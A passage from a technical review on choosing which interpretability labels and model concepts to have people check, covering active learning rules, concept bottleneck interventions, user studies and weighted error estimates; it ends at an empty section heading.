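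Better probabilities would not fix the early failure of uncertainty rules, because uncertain items are the wrong ones to learn from at that stage. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether the rules fail because a classifier with few labels can't judge its own uncertainty. They trained a separate network on all the labels in CIFAR-10 and used its much more reliable margins to choose items for a new classifier. Choosing the most uncertain items still gave poor results at low budgets, even worse than the ordinary uncertainty rules.

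Evidence also suggests that unusual items become useful later, whether or not the classifier is uncertain about them. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reports that a reversed TypiClust, which picks the least typical item, beat random choice at high budgets but was not competitive with the best rules.

Doucet and colleagues turned this into a simple method that starts with TypiClust and then switches to margin. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of skin lesion photographs, and versions of the first two in which some classes were rare. It did consistently well across datasets and budgets, sometimes beating both of the rules it combines. They suggest switching after about 20 labels per class. Judging features "right" or "wrong" would therefore take about 40 labels before the switch, or 40 minutes at a minute per feature. Sorting features into 20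 topics would take about 400 labels, or nearly seven hours.

The figure of 20 comes from classifiers built on a network that had already learned a good embedding from unlabeled photographs. Doucet and colleagues note that the switch comes later without a good embedding. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) points out that the line between a low and a high budget varies from problem to problem. Its method moves gradually from one kind of choice to the other, and it matched or beat the best existing methods in essentially all the paper's tests. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which rules that spread the choices widely across the embedding tend to work best.

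These results may not carry over to checking feature labels. TypiClust works because photographs of the same class lie close together, so the label of one photograph is a good guide to the labels of its neighbors. In a cluster of features about chemistry, right and wrong labels may well be mixed with no pattern. The method looks more promising for sorting features by topic than for finding bad labels.

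### Letting people pick the examples

In all these experiments an algorithm chose the items. A person who can see many items at once may choose better. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes ConceptExtract, a system for teaching a small network to recognize a visual concept, such as stripes or shadow. The system cuts photographs into patches and places similar ones close together. The user picks patches with and without the concept, the network trains on them, and the user looks at the results and picks more.

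The test used 2,533 patches from road scenes, with four rounds of training for each concept. In the comparison version, software chose the patches the network was most uncertain about. This version used 22 patches with the concept and 22 without. Networks trained on patches people chose were more accurate, even when people supplied only eight of each.

People did better with about a third of the examples, but unlike the software, they also drew boxes around the part of each patch that showed the concept. This gave the network less irrelevant detail to learn from. The experiment can't separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of the choices, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't yet know which parts of the interface helped most.

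The users looked for patches that the network had classified confidently but wrongly, which uncertainty rules miss. A person can spot such errors at a glance in a page of small pictures, but passages of text take longer to read, so the advantage would probably shrink for features in a language model.

The embedding also mattered. On the two harder concepts, only about 40% of the network's 50 most confident patches were correct for "bobby cars" (a type of toy car) and about 50% for "dogs". These figures rose to about 70% and 90% when Zhao and colleagues used embeddings from a different, better-trained image model. Choosing better examples may not help much if the embedding barely represents the concept.

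In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) studied when active selection is worth the effort. They taught a simulated robot nine concepts about object positions, such as "near" and "above". Two objects placed at random are often near each other, but one is seldom above the other. For seven of the nine concepts, random scenes contained only about 8 positive cases for every 100 negative ones.

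The researchers compared random queries, queries about scenes where the classifier's output was closest to 0.5, and a random mixture of the two. They also tried making small changes to positive scenes that the robot had already found. The rarer the positive cases were, the more active selection helped. For the concept "near", random queries were already good enough. No strategy was best for every concept, but the mixture was the most consistent. Making small changes to known positive scenes helped most when there were few labels.

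Wrong labels may also be rare, and a pipeline could copy this last strategy. When an annotator finds a bad label, it could next show the annotator features with similar directions or labels. Whether bad labels cluster this way is an open question.

Bobu and colleagues simulated the answers from exact definitions of the concepts, so their results show what ideal annotators would achieve. They also timed an expert user, who took 2 minutes to label 100 scenes and 10 minutes to create 100 by hand. At that labeling rate, the 500 labels that brought accuracy to around 80% would take 10 minutes. If each feature took a minute, 500 answers would take more than eight hours.

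### Searching by concept and by error

Interpretability tools often leave the choice of features to the user. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a concept that the user types in. The system compares this query with the automatic label of every feature in 26 SAEs, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE has 16,384 features, for a total of about 426,000. The system recommends the SAEs with the most labels close to the query, and the user then explores a map of features in one of them.

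The most useful part for checking labels is a plot of passages for a single feature. One axis ranks the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and the other by how closely they match its label. If the label is good, the points lie near the diagonal. A passage that activates the feature strongly but matches the label poorly suggests that the label is incomplete. In one example, the label was "references to plants and plant-related topics", and the user found a passage about a factory through the plot. The feature apparently responded to the word "plant" as well as to the botanical meaning.

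Twelve computer science students, all with some knowledge of SAEs, tried ConceptViz. They spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice. Their average ratings on ten questions ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. Li and colleagues didn't compare it with any other system or report whether people found the right features faster, so the ratings show that people liked ConceptViz but not that it saved them time.

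Searching by label also tends to miss mislabeled features, the ones whose labels most need correcting. If a feature detects poisons but is labeled "cooking ingredients", a search for "poison" probably won't find it. Yan and colleagues, whose tool similarly uses lists of concepts to find features, acknowledge that it depends heavily on the quality of the automatic labels.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that avoids this problem by ranking features according to the model's predictions. In the paper's example, a model sorts news articles into four topics. The user might ask for features linked to technology articles that the model mistakes for business news. For each feature, the tool calculates what percentage of the articles that activate it have this error, and it lists the features with the highest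 percentages first.

These percentages show only correlation, since a feature can be active on difficult articles without contributing to the mistakes. Holding the feature at zero would show whether it contributes. The percentages can also mislead when a feature is active on few articles. If it is active on only two and the model gets both wrong, it scores 100%. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active, so a careful user can spot these cases.

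Ranking by errors also misses features that produce the right answer for the wrong reason. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. If its "red light" concept also responds to pedestrians, the car still stops when it should, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

Five PhD students who study interpretability tested SAEfarer, each exploring the news model for half an hour. They generally found the rankings helpful, though it wasn't obvious how to sort by overall error rate. They also wanted to see whole articles, because with only a short excerpt they sometimes couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article's official topic was wrong. Most wanted to see all the features active on a text instead of one feature at a time. Five people are enough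 to reveal problems like these, but too few to establish how much time the rankings save.

### Active learning in practice

In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in natural language processing about their experience with active learning. Of the 144 who completed the survey, 63 had used it. The researchers then examined 33 projects since 2020 in which people did the labeling, and found that most used an uncertainty rule.

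The respondents judged 91% of these projects successful but said active learning had been effective in only 67%, so some projects evidently succeeded without much help from it. Still, 28 of the 33 respondents would use it again, and only two would not. These figures probably make active learning look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers invited 601 people who had published papers on it.

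Three complaints had persisted since a similar survey in 2009: active learning was complicated to set up, the tools were inadequate, and nobody could tell in advance how much work it would save. The last is a particular problem for interactive interpretability, because a team can't try several selection rules on the same features and keep the best one without collecting most of the labels it hoped to avoid.

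Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, found that the benefits of active learning didn't carry over reliably from one model or task to another. When a team replaces its classifier, the existing labels are for items that were useful to the old one. A new classifier trained on those labels did not consistently do better than one trained on randomly chosen items. Romberg and colleagues asked practitioners what had made active learning less effective and found the same worry, with 15% of answers mentioning dependence on one model and 15% mentioning sampling bias.

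How much this matters depends on what the answers are for. A corrected label in a catalog stays correct whichever classifier chose the feature. But if the answers are mainly for training a classifier that will judge thousands of other labels, replacing that classifier may waste much of the effort. Ranking features by importance avoids this problem because it doesn't use the classifier.

Wrong answers reduce the benefit too. In tests on image classifiers, *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (2020) found that label mistakes shrank the advantage over random choice but did not remove it. Bobu and colleagues found that their method worked with up to about 10% wrong answers but did badly at 25%. They flipped answers at random, whereas people are more likely to make mistakes on the difficult items that an uncertainty rule selects.

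Random choice is therefore a serious alternative to active selection. It needs no setup, and its labels suit any later classifier equally well. Active selection is most likely to beat it when the cases of interest are rare and the embedding is good.

### Why chosen features give the wrong error rate

After checking a few hundred features, a team will want to know what share of all its labels are wrong. It can't simply use the error rate among the features it checked, because the selection rule favored some features over others. Hacohen and colleagues treat active learning as biased sampling in their theory. The bias makes the labeled examples more useful for training but less representative of the whole pool.

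Suppose a classifier marks 1,000 of 10,000 features as risky, and 500 of these have wrong labels. Of the other 9,000, 400 have wrong labels, so the true error rate is 9%. If annotators check 200 features, all from the risky group, they will find about 100 errors and might conclude that half of all labels are wrong. A rule that favors typical features could bias the estimate downward if common patterns are easier to label.

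Weighting can correct the bias if chance played a part in the selection. Let $q_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ was chosen, and let $y_i$ be 1 if its label turned out to be wrong and 0 otherwise. For $N$ features in total, of which annotators checked the set $S$, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the annotators check a random 200 of the risky features and a random 90 of the others. They should find about 100 errors among the risky features and 4 among the others. The raw error rate is 104 out of 290, or 36%. This overstates the rate for the whole pool, because each risky feature checked represents 5 features in the pool, while each of the others represents 100. Weighting the errors accordingly gives 500 plus 400 errors among 10,000 features, an error rate of 9%. This estimate is imprecise, since one more error among the 90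 would raise it by a full percentage point.

This correction is impossible if the system always picks the top-ranked features, because no weight can make up for features that had no chance of being selected. The same bias affects tests of the classifier, because its accuracy on features chosen for being difficult is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

The simplest remedy is to choose some features at random, as in the random audits that some researchers recommend. *Is margin all you need?* (2022) describes a common way to add variety, which is to pick half of each batch by margin and half at random. If the system draws the random half from the whole pool before it applies the margin rule, that half also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. The drawback is that annotators spend half their time on features that the margin rule would not have chosen.

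## Asking people to correct concepts in a prediction

In a concept bottleneck model, a query is about one concept in one prediction. Software can work out in advance how each possible answer would change that prediction, which it can't do for most feature labels. Researchers have therefore studied the choice of question more formally here than in other parts of interactive interpretability. But nearly all of their experiments simulate the annotator, and in most of them the simulated annotator is always right.

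### Choosing the next concept

Suppose a model has to classify the bird in a photograph as a Savannah sparrow or a Le Conte's sparrow. It first predicts the probability $q_i$ that each concept $i$, such as "striped chest", is present. It then uses these probabilities to compute $h$, the probability that the bird is a Savannah sparrow.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the problem a formal statement. Checking concept $i$ costs $c_i$, and the total must stay within a budget $B$. The aim is to find the set $S$ of concepts to check that makes the final label right most often:

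$$\max_S \; \Pr(\text{label correct after checking } S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le B$$

A model with 112 concepts has about 134 million possible sets of five, so in practice software picks one concept at a time. The rule it follows is called an intervention policy. Five are common:

- Random order picks any concept that nobody has checked yet.
- A fixed order is the same for every photograph. One way to build it is to find the concept whose correction improves accuracy most on a set of practice images, then the next best, and so on.
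- Uncertainty picks the concept whose $q_i$ is closest to 0.5.
- Expected information gain picks the concept whose answer should tell us most about the label. If $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the label probabilities with the concept set to present and absent, and $H$ is entropy, the gain is $H(h) - q_i H(h_1) - (1-q_i) H(h_0)$.
- Expected change per unit of cost picks the concept with the highest $q_i(1-q_i)\,|h_1 - h_0|\,/\,c_i$.

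*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses the last of these, which it takes from Joren and colleagues. The factor $q(1-q)$ comes from averaging how far $h$ moves when we learn whether the concept is present. If $h$ changes linearly as $q$ goes from 0 to 1, learning that the concept is present, which happens with probability $q$, moves $h$ by $(1-q)|h_1-h_0|$. Learning that it is absent, which happens with probability $1-q$, moves $h$ by $q|h_1-h_0|$. The average movement is $2q(1-q)|h_1-h_0|$, and dropping the 2 doesn't affect the ranking.

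The table compares two concepts, with invented numbers, when $h$ is 0.75 and each check costs 1.

| Concept | $q$ | $h$ if present | $h$ if absent | Information gain | Expected-change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.17 bits | 0.100 |
| White throat | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.20 bits | 0.072 |

The chest ranks first by both uncertainty and expected-change score. If the chest takes twice as long to check as the throat, its expected-change score drops to 0.050 and the throat ranks first. By information gain, the throat ranks first even when both take equally long to check, because the unlikely answer "absent" would almost settle the species.

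### From fixed orders to learned policies

Chauhan and colleagues built a policy called CooP that adapts to each image. It scores a concept by adding its uncertainty $U_i$ to its influence on the label and subtracting its cost:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha\, U_i + \beta\, \bigl|\, q_i h_1 + (1-q_i) h_0 - h \,\bigr| - \gamma\, c_i$$

Here $h$ is the probability of the label the model currently favors, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are tuned on a separate set of images. The influence term is zero for both sparrow concepts because the possible results average to exactly 0.75, even though either answer would change the label's probability. Results rarely balance so evenly in real models, but the term can still undervalue a concept whose two answers would move the probability in opposite directions.

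CooP beat both random and fixed orders of questions on chest X-rays, knee X-rays and CUB, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes/no concepts. The size of the advantage is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives 5–10% over competitive baselines after five questions, while its results section gives 20–25% over any fixed order. For the chest X-rays, domain experts helped set effort scores of 1, 3 and 10 for concepts that were very easy, moderately difficult and very difficult to label. Taking these scores into account gave better results for the same total effort.

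The simulation assumes that annotators can label concepts that are hard to see in the photograph. In one example, the bird's wings are closed and its tail is in shadow. The fixed order selected bill shape and wing color, which are fairly easy to see, while CooP selected wing shape and the color under the tail, which are harder to see. The experiment could supply these answers because its version of CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept values, decided by majority vote. An annotator with only the photograph would have had to guess, or recognize the species and recall what its tail looks like.

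*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared six policies, including one that can't be used in practice because it needs the true concept values. On CUB, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 in order of uncertainty. On a set of skin images, a policy based on the expected change in the prediction did best, though its lead over random order was smaller. Dividing a fixed number of corrections across a batch so that harder images got more worked better than giving every image the same number.

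Some policies need more computing than others, and Shin and colleagues included this in a model of total time. Let $\tau_g$ be the time to predict the concepts, $\tau_f$ the time to compute the label from them, and $\tau_i$ the time a person needs for one correction. With $k$ concepts and $n$ corrections, the totals are

$$T_{\text{uncertainty}} = \tau_g + \tau_f + n\tau_i \qquad\qquad T_{\text{change}} = \tau_g + (2k+2)\,\tau_f + n\tau_i$$

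The second is longer because the software has to try both values of every concept. Suppose there are 100 concepts, predicting them takes 0.01 seconds, and computing the label takes 0.0001 seconds. Trying all the values then adds about 0.02 seconds, which is trivial compared with the 10 seconds a person needs per answer. Random order is better only when computing is slow or expensive compared with human time, which Shin and colleagues call a hypothetical case. The formula assumes that the software ranks the concepts once. Ranking them again after every answer would multiply the extra time by roughly the number of answers.

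In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) pointed out that these models had never been trained to make good use of corrections. Their system, IntCEM, is trained on simulated series of corrections, with a loss that penalizes a wrong label more heavily after the corrections than before them. It also learns a policy for choosing corrections by imitating an ideal policy that has access to the right label and always picks the correction that most raises that label's probability.

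When the concepts to correct were chosen at random, IntCEM beat every other model tested on all five tasks. After many corrections, it also did better than an otherwise identical model whose corrections were chosen by the ideal policy. Its own policy matched or beat CooP and ran up to about twice as fast. However, a model trained to respond strongly to corrections also responds strongly to wrong ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mention deliberate sabotage, but honest mistakes could have the same effect. They assumed every answer was correct and left user studies for later.

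### Uncertainty compared with information gain

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared three policies on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset with 100 concepts. The table gives percent accuracy for a stochastic concept bottleneck model, which learns how concepts vary together so that correcting one also updates the others. The averages cover the whole run, from no concepts corrected to all concepts corrected.

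| Data | Random, after 5 | Uncertainty, after 5 | Information gain, after 5 | Random, average | Uncertainty, average | Information gain, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 61.4 | 62.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| CUB | 76.1 | 87.9 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.4 | 71.4 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

After five corrections, choosing concepts by information gain was clearly ahead on two datasets, and choosing by uncertainty was ahead on CUB. The gaps were much smaller over the whole run, so the choice of policy matters most when people can make only a few corrections. On CIFAR-10, the model was about 71% accurate with no corrections and less accurate after five random ones. Park attributes such early drops to how the model spreads a correction to other concepts, which can push them in the wrong direction.

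Park's own model spreads corrections differently. It sorts images into hidden groups with typical combinations of concepts. Suppose there are two equally common groups, dressed-up people and everyone else. Among dressed-up people, 90% wear earrings and 90% wear necklaces. Among everyone else, 10% wear each. Before anyone answers a question about an image, the chance of a necklace is 50%. Once someone confirms that the person in the image is wearing earrings, that person is 90% likely to be dressed up, and the chance of a necklace rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$.

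With questions chosen by uncertainty, five corrections on CUB brought this model to 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for one that treats concepts as independent. The 20-point gap between the best and worst models was larger than the 12-point gap between the best and worst policies in the table. A team that can ask only a few questions may gain more from a model that uses each answer well than from a better way of choosing the questions.

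All these answers came from stored labels. The CIFAR-10 labels came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so a "correct" answer there is one that agrees with CLIP.

### When corrections do harm

Park also simulated mistakes by flipping answers at random. On CIFAR-10, when 20% of answers were wrong and the model treated every answer as correct, its accuracy averaged 67.3% over the run, lower than the 71.5% it reached with no help. Giving the model the expected error rate raised the average to 78.5%. In the earrings example, a "yes" from someone who is wrong 20% of the time should raise the chance of a necklace to only 69%.

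Skirzyński and colleagues found that asking more questions can also backfire. Their test uses drawings of invented robots, whose type depends on body features such as head shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate without corrections. The next table shows its accuracy after corrections from three sources.

| Source of corrections | Up to 1 per robot | Up to 3 per robot | All concepts |
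|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

Asking the simulated expert one question worked better than asking three, because the later answers replaced predictions that were often already right. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was about as accurate overall as the simulated expert, but its answers didn't help. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, where it did no better than chance. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees and left the rest unchanged, the language model's answers helped and the simulated expert's did not.

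Replacing a model's concept predictions with their true values can make it less accurate. In another version of the robot task, CLIP had supplied the concept labels for training. Accuracy fell from 71.9% with no corrections to 53.6% when the software replaced every concept on the selected robots with its true value. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" the model with its own predictions, rounded to yes or no. On the robots affected, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 points for the true values. Rounding therefore caused most of the loss. The exact probabilities had carried extra information about the robot's type, a problem known as leakage, and any correction removed that information.

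Shin and colleagues traced a similar failure to the way researchers prepare CUB. They made corrections only on photographs where the model already had every concept right, so nothing should have changed, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. The usual preparation marks a concept as absent when the relevant body part isn't visible, so a black tern with hidden wings is recorded as not having black wings. Even a policy that chooses questions perfectly can fail if the stored answers are wrong in this way.

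### What people do when they can correct concepts

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest user study so far, with two experiments and 705 people recruited online. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The task was familiar, but the concepts, such as "time pressure", were partly subjective. In the second, 342 people had to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. Few would have known the birds, but the concepts were visible features such as a striped chest.

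Each person saw ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four levels of support and gave no feedback on their answers. People who saw concepts saw six, each marked as detected or not detected.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
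| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them. But seeing the concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. For birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than those who saw only the label. People who could change the concepts scored about three points higher than the 80% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

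In the groups that could change concepts, 31 of 87 people (36%) never did so for emails, and 30 of 86 (35%) never did so for birds. Without those 30, accuracy on birds rises to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone. Accuracy was also higher on birds where people changed something (88%) than on birds where they didn't (79%). Neither pattern appeared for emails. People who use the controls may be more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because leaving out the inactive people made no difference for emails.

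People were more likely to change wrong concepts than right ones. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones for emails, and 33% and 5% for birds. But right concepts usually outnumber wrong ones. If the model got 48 of a person's 60 concepts right, a person changing concepts at the email rates would fix about three wrong ones and make about four right ones wrong. At the bird rates, they would fix about four and make about two wrong. These estimates probably overstate the damage, because some of the changes may have been experiments that people then undid. The damage may still help explain why corrections were associated with better answers only for birds.

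People who could change concepts were slightly more confident about birds than people working alone, with a median of 4 instead of 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Being able to change concepts had no effect on confidence about emails. Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the kinds of support, but people who had changed concepts were less inclined than people who saw only the label to agree that the model could beat a novice. This was one of eight questions about trust, but the result appeared in both experiments.

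Bogani and colleagues conclude that correction works best when the task is hard, the concepts are clear and people take part actively. The experiments can't separate the first two conditions, because the unfamiliar task was also the one with clear concepts.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much smaller study, looks more closely at why people change concepts. The researchers asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, and 104 others, mostly university staff and students, to play 15 games of Blackjack each. All the dermatologists and 52 of the players could change concepts with sliders, and seven of the dermatologists and 23 of the players did.

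Only about a third of the players' 243 changes looked like corrections, where the player moved a concept once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. The rest looked like attempts to see how the model would react. Players agreed with the model more often on moves where they had changed a concept (86.7% against 77.1%), but they did not play significantly better, and Furby and colleagues see signs of over-trust. Dermatologists who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

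In most cases people's changes made the concepts more accurate, but they improved the model's labels only for players who had a deliberately weakened model. Furby and colleagues infer that people and the model give different weight to the same concepts. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bogani and colleagues note that sliders are confusing for concepts that are either true or false.

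### Adjusting policies for real annotators

Neither user study tested an intervention policy, because participants chose which concepts to change. Someone who ignores six clickable boxes might well answer a direct question about one of them. The 35% figure is therefore evidence that people may ignore optional controls, but it doesn't predict how many would ignore a query. If 35% did ignore every query and the rest answered perfectly, the 18-point gain from five uncertainty-based corrections on CUB would shrink to about 12 points.

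Nonresponse that is equally common for every concept lowers the gain but leaves the ranking alone. Mistakes can change the ranking, because some concepts are harder to judge than others. If an annotator gets concept $i$ wrong with probability $e_i$, and the model allows for this, the expected movement in the label shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2e_i$. The score becomes

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{q_i(1-q_i)\,|h_1-h_0|\,(1-2e_i)}{c_i}$$

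Suppose the model is unsure about the sparrow's chest because a branch covers most of it. The annotator can't see the chest well either, and is wrong about it 30% of the time but about the throat only 5%. The chest's score falls from 0.100 to 0.040 and the throat's from 0.072 to 0.065, so it is now better to ask about the throat.

Policies tuned on perfect or randomly flipped answers will therefore tend to ask people about concepts that are hard for everyone, like the tail in shadow, and will keep asking after the answers have stopped helping. A team could estimate $e_i$ by having several people label a small sample of images for each concept, using only what is visible in the image. It could then compare the policy with random order using real annotators, measuring both their time and the accuracy of the final labels.

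## Choosing the evidence shown and combining noisy answers

An annotator judges a feature from a handful of inputs, so the choice of inputs limits which labeling errors the annotator can find. Most studies show annotators the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls this perhaps the most common way to test a label. Crowdworkers look at these inputs, and the label's score is the share that contain the label's concept.

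### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a feature fires on 100 photographs of wet dogs in a collection of 50,000, and its label is "dog", which fits 5,000 of the photographs. Every activating example shows a dog, so the label scores 100%, even though the feature does not fire on 4,900 of the dogs. A label can also be too narrow and still score 100%. If the feature fires on all dogs but most strongly on wet ones, the top examples suggest the label "wet dog", which fits all of those examples.

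People also learn little about weaker activations from the strongest examples, as Zimmermann and colleagues' harder test suggested. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues that labels based on extreme activations are good approximations for many purposes but miss information in mid-level activations. That information may include statistical associations that someone looking for shortcuts would want to find, such as a link between a profession and a gender.

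Other evidence favors the strongest activations. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the most reliable evidence for a concept is concentrated in a small set of highly activated tokens. Both findings can be true, because strong activations may be the best way to tell whether a concept is present in a text, while a label that describes only those activations poorly describes when the feature fires.

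The simple remedy is to divide a feature's activations into bands by strength and show the annotator a few passages from each. Displaying the strength beside each passage lets the annotator see where the label stops fitting. A purely random sample would contain few strong examples, because weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones.

The tally then needs weighting. Suppose an annotator checks five passages from each of three bands. The label fits all five from the top 1% of activations, four from the next 9%, and one from the remaining 90%. The raw count is 10 out of 15, or 67%, but the estimated share of all activations that fit the label is

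$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.09 \times 0.8 + 0.90 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

or 26%. Whether 26% is damning depends on how much the weak activations matter. If they are mostly noise, a label that covers the top tenth may be good enough.

### When the feature should fire and doesn't

Sampling across activation strengths still shows only inputs that activate the feature, so it can't reveal that the wet-dog feature doesn't activate on dry dogs. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to activate on text similar to their activating examples. They gave a language model 15 activating passages for each feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature.

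The features came from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. These figures cover only fairly common features that still fired when the researchers shortened the passages. Nearly 80% of the original sample did not meet these conditions, so the rate among all features could be quite different.

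Tian and colleagues tested whether the language model had written poor imitations by asking people to compare single passages with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where each passage came from. People rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Reading the activating examples carefully would therefore not have exposed the problem.

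An annotator needs to see some passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature, like the English sentence containing "rihgt" for feature 1013764. Sometimes a narrower label will exclude them. If nobody can tell them apart from the activating examples, the feature is unreliable and rewording the label won't fix it. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, doesn't activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead.

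### Correlation as the target

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, score a label in a way that penalizes both excessive breadth and excessive narrowness. Let $a_i$ be the feature's activity on image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the labeled concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The score is the correlation between the two over all $N$ images:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i\, \bar c_i$$

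The bars mean subtracting each quantity's average and then dividing by its standard deviation. A perfect match scores 1, and an unrelated label scores about 0. If the wet-dog feature fires equally strongly on all 100 wet dogs and nowhere else, "wet dog" scores 1 and "dog" scores 0.13.

The drawback is that it is expensive to have people check every image for the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that labeling 50,000 images would cost about $600 for one neuron-label pair, and that a study of a few thousand neurons could cost nearly $1 million.

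Checking a random sample takes less effort but works badly for rare concepts, because a correlation can't be calculated without a positive example. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a uniform random sample of 180 contains about two examples on average, and about one sample in six contains none. A concept as specific as one ImageNet class appears in only about 50 of the 50,000 images, so 84% of samples contain none.

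### Letting a cheap model choose the images

Importance sampling draws informative images more often and then removes the resulting bias by weighting, just as a team can when it estimates an error rate from selectively chosen features. The best probability for drawing image $x_i$ is proportional to the size of its contribution to the correlation:

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar a_i\, \bar c_i|$$

This formula requires the answers that the raters have yet to give. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore replaced $c_i$ with a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They mixed the resulting probabilities, $q^{\text{SigLIP}}$, with uniform ones, $p$:

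$$q(x) = 0.8\, q^{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\, p(x)$$

Each sampled image then gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, so the estimated correlation from a sample $S$ of $n$ images is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, \bar a_i\, \bar c_i$$

The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection, even images that SigLIP scores wrongly, and caps each weight at $1/0.2 = 5$.

Suppose, for simplicity, that SigLIP flags 500 of the 50,000 images and the guided part of the formula draws only from those, all equally often. In a sample of 180, about 144 images are flagged, each with a weight of about 1/80, and about 36 are not, each with a weight of 5. If raters see the concept in every flagged image and in no others, the weighted estimate of its frequency is 1%, which is correct. Guided sampling finds rare concepts with few ratings, but it makes the estimate very sensitive to some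 individual mistakes. A single mistaken "yes" on one of the 36 unflagged images adds $5/180$, raising the estimate to 3.8%.

Guided sampling reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirteenth as many images. The benefit depended on how well SigLIP could detect a neuron's concept, as Oikarinen and colleagues found in simulations with 180 images and no rater mistakes. For neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly, guided sampling had an average error of 9% in the estimated correlation, compared with 68% for uniform sampling. Both methods had an error of about 27% for neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected little better than chance.

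Many SAE features in language models detect things for which no reliable, low-compute detector exists. The researchers also tried sampling images in proportion to the square of the neuron's activity, mixed with the same uniform component. This worked less well than SigLIP's guidance but much better than uniform sampling, and it uses only activity the pipeline has already recorded.

### How much to believe a "yes"

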